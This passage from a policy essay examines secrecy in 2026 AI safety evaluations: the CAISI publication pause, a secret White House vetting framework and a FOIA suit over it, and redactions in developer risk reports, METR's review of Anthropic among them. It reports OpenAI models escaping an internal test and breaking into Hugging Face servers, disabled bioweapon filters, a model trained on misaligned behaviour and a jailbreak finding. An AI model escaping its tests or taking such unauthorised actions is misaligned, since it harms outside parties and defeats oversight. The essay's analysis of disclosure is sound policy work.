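Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June 2026 to object. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI's research be made public "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers. He also gave a national security reason for disclosure, which was that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

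On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a U.S. Senate letter of August 2026 about the undisclosed standards for access to models, officials cited a national security concern without disclosing it, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic shut both models off worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

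A newly found jailbreak is among the most reasonable things to keep secret temporarily, because anyone who learns it can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. This reason justifies withholding the method until the fix, but not withholding the fact that a jailbreak exists or how serious it is.

### What still came out

NIST still released some results during the pause. On 17 July it published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model with downloadable weights. The centre judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

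NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) six days later. The two institutes had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, the strongest models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

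Six weeks after the reported pause, NIST published dangerous-capability results for leading American models. Testers had switched off the models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. If officials thought all such scores were too dangerous to release, they did not apply that view consistently. More likely, the administration still wanted to publish comparisons that showed Chinese models behind, and accepted that these would include some figures on American models.

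The centre also lost two directors between April and July. The first lost the job in April, within days of his appointment, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report described in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* names Arvind Raman, who runs the office that oversees the centre, as the temporary replacement.

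By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politics alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring more attention and money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* also states that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The July reports show that the stop was less sudden than this suggests, although UK AISI has published much more since then.

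Some of the centre's work has reached the public through a partner. On 28 October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful ends. Scale developed it with CAISSI under an agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

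Scale published these aggregate results but withheld the test data. It said it did so because models learn tests that circulate widely, which makes high scores less meaningful. This justifies withholding the questions, even if none of them could help a poisoner, but not the scores.

### A framework that only some companies had seen

The government completed the rules for its reviews on time. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished, but would not describe it. The next day several large technology companies went to the White House to go through the current draft, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that officials had no plans to make it public.

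Reporters learned part of the framework's contents from people who had attended the briefings, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either part of that test. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model for 30 days. During that time the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use.

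The framework exempts models with downloadable weights, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption matches what CAISI has published. Its July reports covered models outside the framework, and it has published no comparable report on a model that went through the framework.

More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic facts as unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Conner also asked whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The answer would affect UK AISI, which has tested American models before their release.

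Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. It may have been, since the administration was considering widening the document's scope. But an agency can publish a rule and amend it later, and officials had been clearing trusted partners since June.

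A Semafor column offered a more sympathetic explanation. The columnist agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and noted that the government has no secret methods for approving medicines or checking car safety. But he thought the public should worry less that officials were hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argued that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that private companies understand the subject better than the government does. He saw the framework's practical use as an early look at what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and defence, and which a government would want to keep private anyway.

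This is a good reason to protect what the government learns from a particular model, but a weaker reason to hide the length of the review or how officials choose partners. If the framework contains little of substance, releasing it would do little harm.

Several critics made the same distinction between tests and rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, but warned CBN that the NSA director's wide discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

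In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. They argued in a letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that Congress needed to see the administration's rules while writing its own. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists made the broader complaint that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions for decisions about AI when it could have evidence to verify.

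### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

In its requests of 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for the same information about the review framework and GOLD EAGLE, including the names of companies that were only under consideration. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July without naming any participating company.

Protect Democracy states in paragraph 35 of its complaint that it "does not seek classified information" and that its requests exclude the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group sent no requests to NIST or CAISI. It sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

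Protect Democracy filed suit on 1 September and asked the court to order production of the records by the end of the month. ONCD had told the group that a reply would take more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group argued that ordinary delay would make the records useless, since developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months under rules that outsiders could not examine. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September. The Act shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be in trouble without it.

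The complaint also contrasts the government's unreleased framework with OpenAI's disclosure of a recent incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what had gone wrong. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. Protect Democracy argued that without the framework, outside researchers could not tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure.

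The first records arrived in mid-September, when the science office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the pages. Readers could learn little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October with the letter and Vaughn index, withholding every record.

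According to Bot Mutiny's account of the index, the framework is a Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and the only legal authority the government identified was a draft executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one. The 28 messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were choosing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms, so the agencies either have no such document, did not find it, or did not treat it as covered by the request.

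The letter also cites the same Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as the statute behind the Exemption 3 claim. The Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so the government will have to explain how it covers a set of rules that its own officials wrote. The Act more plausibly covers the messages naming partners, since the government says the names came from lists that companies submitted, but a customer list is not obviously information about a cyber threat.

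Exemption 5 fits the draft order well but the framework less well, because the framework was final and the government had shown it to outside companies. The letter relies on three privileges under this exemption, covering presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had already argued in August that ONCD and the agencies applying the framework have no executive privilege to claim.

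Exemption 1 may still apply despite the August remark that the framework was unclassified. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. No ruling on any of these claims had appeared by early November.

### Whether the government is making a mosaic argument

No official document in these disputes is known to invoke mosaic theory by name. Neither Bot Mutiny's account of the October letter and index nor the published accounts of the June pause mention a mosaic-theory argument. Some of the stated reasons could support such an argument, but others are unrelated to it.

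| Stated reason | What it was meant to protect | Resemblance to a mosaic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models could help attackers | CAISI's reports, from June | Partial: officials would have to show that the reports themselves help |
| Release would gravely damage national security (Exemption 1) | The framework and the partner messages | Possible, most of all for a full list of partners |
| A cybersecurity statute protects the information (Exemption 3) | The framework and the partner messages | None: the question is what the statute covers |
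| The names come from confidential customer lists (Exemption 4) | The partner messages | Slight: a compiled list may reveal more than single names, but the harm is commercial |
| The records contain advice or deliberation (Exemption 5) | The framework and the draft order | None |
| The document is still changing | The framework, in August | None |

The reported reason for the June pause concerns dangerous models, but a report on a dangerous model is not always dangerous itself. To make this a mosaic argument, officials would have to explain how an attacker could use the report. One plausible explanation is that the Kimi K3 assessment would help a criminal choose among downloadable models, and a report that also listed each model's weak points would help more. But withholding the scores would do little to prevent this, since anyone can run the public tests on these models.

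The partner list is the closest parallel to the detainee names in the 2003 case. One name reveals little, and some companies may announce their access themselves. But a complete list would show which banks and power companies had used a new model before its release to find flaws in their software, and an attacker could concentrate on those that had not. If the government made this argument, it would at least have identified an adversary and what that adversary could infer.

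Even so, the danger would shrink with time. The organisations left off the June list could use Mythos 5 once the government lifted its controls. After they had repaired their software, the old list would be of little use to an attacker. The government could withhold recent names and release older ones, or give the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them. Instead, it has withheld all 28 messages, including those from June.

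The press coverage weakens any mosaic argument for withholding the framework. The 30-day review, the secure environment and the exemption for open models are already public, so releasing the framework would give an adversary only official confirmation and whatever the reporters missed. The most sensitive details are probably the thresholds for covered models. Protect Democracy has agreed to do without those, and a judge could read the seven pages in private to see whether the government can black out the thresholds and release the rest.

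## What AI developers publish, redact and share in private

While the US government was publishing less, outsiders could still read the developers' own reports. Developers usually release each major model with a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Many also have a frontier safety framework, a policy on which results would make them add safeguards or pause. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover both the models it sells and those it uses only internally. Developers choose most of what goes into these documents.

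### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about building, testing and selling their main models. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies since 2024, which may explain part of the fall, but these changes don't easily explain why Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

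Companies usually disclosed that they had tested for risks, and often disclosed the results. But they described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only sometimes let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that a model had already seen the answers. In the Alder example, leaving out the methods would mean publishing the 63% score without the description of method or the elicitation settings.

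Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more. Both scored in the middle of the index, as did Google, Amazon and Meta. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company had room to improve, although aviation may be a harsh standard for such a young industry.

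Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This limits what readers can learn from a published result. If Alder's developer had promised safeguards only for "severe" risk, a reader who knew the 63% score still could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so their scores do not measure how the companies behave.

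### A failed safeguard that Anthropic made public

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 disclosed an embarrassing failure, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

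Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from other sources. The company found no clear malicious use, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

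This disclosure belongs in the last row of the Alder table, safeguard weaknesses. Anthropic published it about four months after the lapse ended, when an attacker could do little with the information. Outsiders could learn from it how the protection had failed and how many people the lapse had affected.

The lapse also shows why a developer should report results both with and without safeguards. Suppose Alder answers 63% of the questions with its refusals and filters removed but only 5% in the release version. The 5% measures what an ordinary customer can get, and the gap measures how much depends on the safeguards working. For 11 months, a score measured with the filters on would have understated what Anthropic's contractors could get, although the models' trained refusals presumably still applied.

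The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other awkward admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the honesty of its own report. According to iXBT, the review found that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. As Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5 was hardly an independent reviewer, but it had seen documents that outsiders had not.

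Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the scope of its redactions and on changes to its thresholds. iXBT reports that Anthropic loosened its threshold for biological weapons, which used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Stelling and colleagues had criticized companies for weakening commitments without recording the change. Anthropic did list this change, so readers can dispute it.

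### METR's review of Anthropic

The most heavily redacted assessment of 2026 concerned the speed of AI research. If AI systems help to build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit, to measure how far this was already happening at the company. METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

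Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the efficiency of its algorithms, figures on computing power and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of this access, which adds that Anthropic refused a small number of items as too sensitive. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.)

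METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

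| Subject | What the public can read | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Models are improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | More detailed estimates |
| Cause | Mostly the use of AI in research, and not more computing power for training | Exactly what drives the speed-up |
| Possible bottlenecks | No evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months | The analysis of each bottleneck |
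| Evidence METR saw | A summary list | The detailed description |

The estimate of speed is the easiest of these findings to assess. METR based it partly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff reports are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but notes that the figure came from informal polls and interviews. Either the employees overestimated their extra productivity, or most of it did not speed up the company's progress.

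Outsiders have much less evidence about bottlenecks, although the finding about them matters most for what happens next. METR wrote that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Another expert might read that evidence differently, but only METR and Anthropic have seen it.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a fuller explanation in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR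 was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said that Anthropic was still weighing it.

This reason concerns competition and the pace of AI progress. McCandlish did not suggest that the figures would help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. It may still be a good reason, since a rival that copied Anthropic's methods could reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If CAISI held the full METR report, FOIA's Exemption 4 might protect the commercial secrets, but no exemption covers a wish to slow the whole industry down.

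METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like a Vaughn index, the table shows readers roughly what is missing and which conclusions depend on it, but nobody can overrule Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, though he accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

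### Omissions that leave no mark

Readers can see where a developer has redacted a document, but they may not be able to tell when a developer's summary leaves out evidence or doubts.

Anthropic's August report came in a public and a private version, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two already. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

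The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

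A report without redactions can give readers less to check than a redacted one. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

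Other reviews have been easier to rely on. METR (2025) examined the redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged them justified on balance and accurately marked. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can learn a good deal from this assurance, because METR has seen the evidence. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

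### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks.

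SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could make a mosaic argument on the public-safety and security grounds, but it can redact trade secrets without claiming that publication would endanger anyone.

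Developers could use trade secret protection to redact a great deal. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined the California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills while they were still drafts. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Even the fact that a model has a certain ability might qualify, so Alder's developer could try to redact the main finding. Hattingh also imagines a new testing method so simple that a competitor could copy it from the basic idea alone. The developer could then lawfully redact the entire method, and readers would have no way to judge the result.

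Some claims of trade secrecy will also be wrong. Usually only a court decides whether information is a trade secret, so a company with an arguable claim can redact the information and may never have to defend the claim. The drafts outside California let state officials request the unredacted framework, but did not require them to do so and did not specify what they could do with it. The Illinois and Michigan drafts added outside auditors, but the developer would choose them, and they might have little interest in disputing a trade secret claim.

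Hattingh proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Developers could still redact information on safety or security grounds. They would also have to send their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials contest claims of secrecy and let members of the public petition them to do so.

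He thought that states should act early because of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property, including trade secrets, without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that disclosing a pesticide company's data could be a taking only if the company had submitted the data under a promise of confidentiality that was still in force. In 2002 an appeals court went further and struck down a law on publishing tobacco ingredients, although nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy. The longer AI developers can redact freely, the stronger their argument that they relied on being able to do so.

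These changes would improve the handling of redactions but would do little about omissions. Hattingh points out that developers could still decide what to put in a framework and how to word it. His proposal would not have changed the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", and it would not have applied to the METR assessment, which Anthropic commissioned voluntarily.

The European Union relies more on private reporting. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under its AI Act send the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. Each report includes random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An EU official could therefore read some of Alder's transcripts, which no American law would require the developer to publish. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive material and anything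 that would weaken its safeguards.

Under this system, a regulator can compare the public summary with the full report, which nobody outside METR could do for Anthropic's August figures. This does not necessarily mean the public learns more. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the Code scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Their study came out in the Code's first year, which is too early to judge the Code's effect.

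### Why a developer might publish or hide a result

An alarming result can be good advertising. A model that finds software flaws better than any human is dangerous, but security companies will want to buy it. METR published its finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace while Anthropic was preparing for what KSL described as possibly the largest stock-market listing ever. Investors may have welcomed the finding, even though Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

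The August report does not fit that explanation well, because a company that wanted to boast would be unlikely to publish a smaller speed-up than METR later judged it to be. The lower figure could have helped Anthropic avoid admitting that it had reached its own threshold. It could also have been an honest judgement, since the private version shows that the company thought its estimate was probably too high. Readers of the public version could not have told which explanation was right.

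Developers can also use security as an excuse to hide a failure. Anthropic could have made a plausible security argument for keeping quiet about the 11-month lapse in its biological filters, and OpenAI could have done the same when its models broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published long accounts instead. These cases show that developers sometimes disclose embarrassing results, but not how often they hide them, because successfully hidden results can't be counted.

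Outsiders can partly check a developer's stated reasons for withholding information by seeing whether it publishes once those reasons no longer hold. A security reason mostly stops applying once the flaw is fixed, and a commercial reason should weaken as rivals catch up. If Anthropic still withholds its 2026 bottleneck analysis after other companies have reached the same speed, the roadmap argument will no longer explain why.

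## The case for withholding whole categories of results

Anthropic went through METR's report passage by passage and chose what to black out. Under categorical withholding, a government agency would skip that step. If the rule covered biology results, CAISI would release no part of the Alder file, and its staff would not have to explain how releasing a particular score could cause harm.

The case starts from the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the term and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The paper catalogued these risks without weighing them against the benefits of openness. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to biology, and Shevlane and colleagues described similar hazards in testing AI models. None of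 these papers argues for withholding whole categories of results, and Shevlane and colleagues want developers to consider reporting their results to outsiders. But a supporter of categorical withholding can build most of the case from the hazards these papers describe.

### Telling an attacker which model to trust

A person with no laboratory training can't easily tell when an AI model is wrong. Alder answers every question, and its wrong answers may be worded as confidently as its right ones. A table of its scores by topic would show an attacker which topics to trust it on and which to take to a human expert instead.

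Suppose a project has three stages, all of which must go right. Alder's advice is right 90% of the time at the first stage, 80% at the second and 30% at the third. The attackers can afford one expert, who would be right 90% of the time at any stage. If they don't know where Alder is weak and assign the expert to a stage at random, their chance of success is about 37%. With the table, they put the expert on the third stage and the chance rises to about 65%. These figures are invented, but they show how a table that contains no biological information could help someone carry out a biological attack.

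A published comparison of models could help attackers in a similar way. Attackers who try several commercial models risk being noticed by the companies that monitor their use, while a published ranking lets them go straight to the best one. Lewis and colleagues warn that information may be especially hazardous when it replaces something a malicious group lacks. A ranking would replace both the skill to assess a model's answers and the time to test it.

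The rest of the Alder file carries other risks. Shevlane and colleagues point out that someone could train a different model on the questions from a dangerous-capability test. The prompts that got the best performance out of Alder might also work on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution about elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find.

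Critics object that withholding a whole category also withholds results that would not help an attacker. The headline finding would not have helped the attackers in the example, because it does not reveal which stage Alder is bad at. A null result, in which a model gave no useful help, might even deter an attacker.

Supporters have a good reason for withholding null results too. If CAISI published every reassuring result and withheld only the alarming ones, people could infer an alarming result from a missing report. For example, someone who knew that CAISI had tested ten models and saw nine reassuring reports could guess what it had found in the tenth. Withholding all ten would prevent this inference.

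Withholding a whole category of results works only if everyone else withholds it too. That is unlikely for models on public sale, because some state laws require developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. If Alder's developer has already announced that the model crossed its biology threshold, CAISI would hide very little by withholding the same finding. The case for withholding topic scores, test questions and elicitation settings is much stronger, because developers rarely publish them in full.

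### Drawing attention to a route to harm

Bostrom uses "data hazard" for information whose details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and "idea hazard" for cases in which the general idea is enough because a capable person can work out the rest. Shevlane and colleagues describe an idea hazard when they warn that a test result could demonstrate a new offensive technology and encourage others to invest in it. They repeat an observation about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

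Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which can arise even when all the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for an effective one. Defenders who study their worst weaknesses shorten that search if their conclusions get out. Testers who write dangerous-capability evaluations do such studies, since they begin by choosing the threats that worry them most.

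The best-known example comes from al-Qaeda. After the US-led war in Afghanistan began in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One held a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999 after reading most of a book on biological and chemical weapons. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes the message. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, extremely dangerous as these weapons were, his side had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". He had in mind the enemy's frequent warnings about how simply people could make such weapons from common materials. He and Atif started a weapons programme the next month.

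Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

George Tenet, CIA director at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons. American warnings may therefore have directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons without creating it.

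The former CIA officer Mowatt-Larssen argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that al-Qaeda's leaders chose weapons for their effect on a target and cared little about how easy they were to get. Al-Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway with a crude cyanide device because he wanted "something better". If Mowatt-Larssen is right, a public remark that a weapon is easy to make would not have been enough to interest the leaders. But al-Zawahiri's message also stressed that germ weapons could be as destructive as nuclear ones, which is the kind of effect the leaders wanted.

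The group's interest in biological weapons did not give it the ability to make them. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his replacement had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar after the war began. The message is good evidence that public warnings can influence what a hostile group tries to do, but it provides little evidence on whether they make an attack more likely to succeed.

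Supporters of secrecy can answer that AI changes this. Al-Zawahiri told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and the group spent years looking for one. If such a group read in a report that Alder troubleshoots experiments better than specialists, it would learn that it could get some of that expertise from the model. The group would still need the pathogen, which Alder cannot supply.

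This argument is most persuasive when few people have thought of the threat. Developers, officials and journalists have often warned that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, so one more report would draw little new attention to that danger. A rule covering all biology results would therefore withhold many reports to keep back the few that describe an unfamiliar danger.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that malicious people can learn which approaches experts find most dangerous by following a public argument over whether to release something.

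Supporters can use this to argue for a general rule. An agency that routinely withholds every biology result does not single any of them out, whereas refusing to release one report makes people wonder what it contains. But the agency has to adopt the rule early. CAISI had published results before its reported pause, so the pause became news.

### Informing rival governments

A government's test results can interest foreign governments for reasons unrelated to any single attack. Bostrom calls it an enemy hazard when information makes an adversary stronger. If CAISI published Alder's results before the model went on sale, a foreign government would learn how capable the next American models were, which dangers American testers could detect, and perhaps which ones they had missed.

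Lewis and colleagues give an example from before the Second World War. Western powers revealed no technical secrets when they publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, but Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful. This helped inspire Japan's own programme.

Test questions are also valuable to a rival because they could help it game the test. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to pass a known test without making it any safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. They suggest that testers keep some questions private. CAISI tests Chinese models, so a Chinese developer that had CAISI's questions could make a model look safer or more capable than it was.

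But foreign governments are the adversaries that least need help. Once Alder is on sale, their laboratories can test it themselves. Lewis and colleagues reason that sophisticated adversaries probably already know whatever is easy to discover, so secrecy hinders unsophisticated groups more. CAISI has itself published scores for leading American models.

Nobody abroad can test a model before its release, as supporters can point out, but this justifies secrecy only for a time. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep military secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months. If that gap is typical of Chinese models, a result showing what an American model can do would be of little use to a Chinese laboratory after a year, since it would have a similar model of its own.

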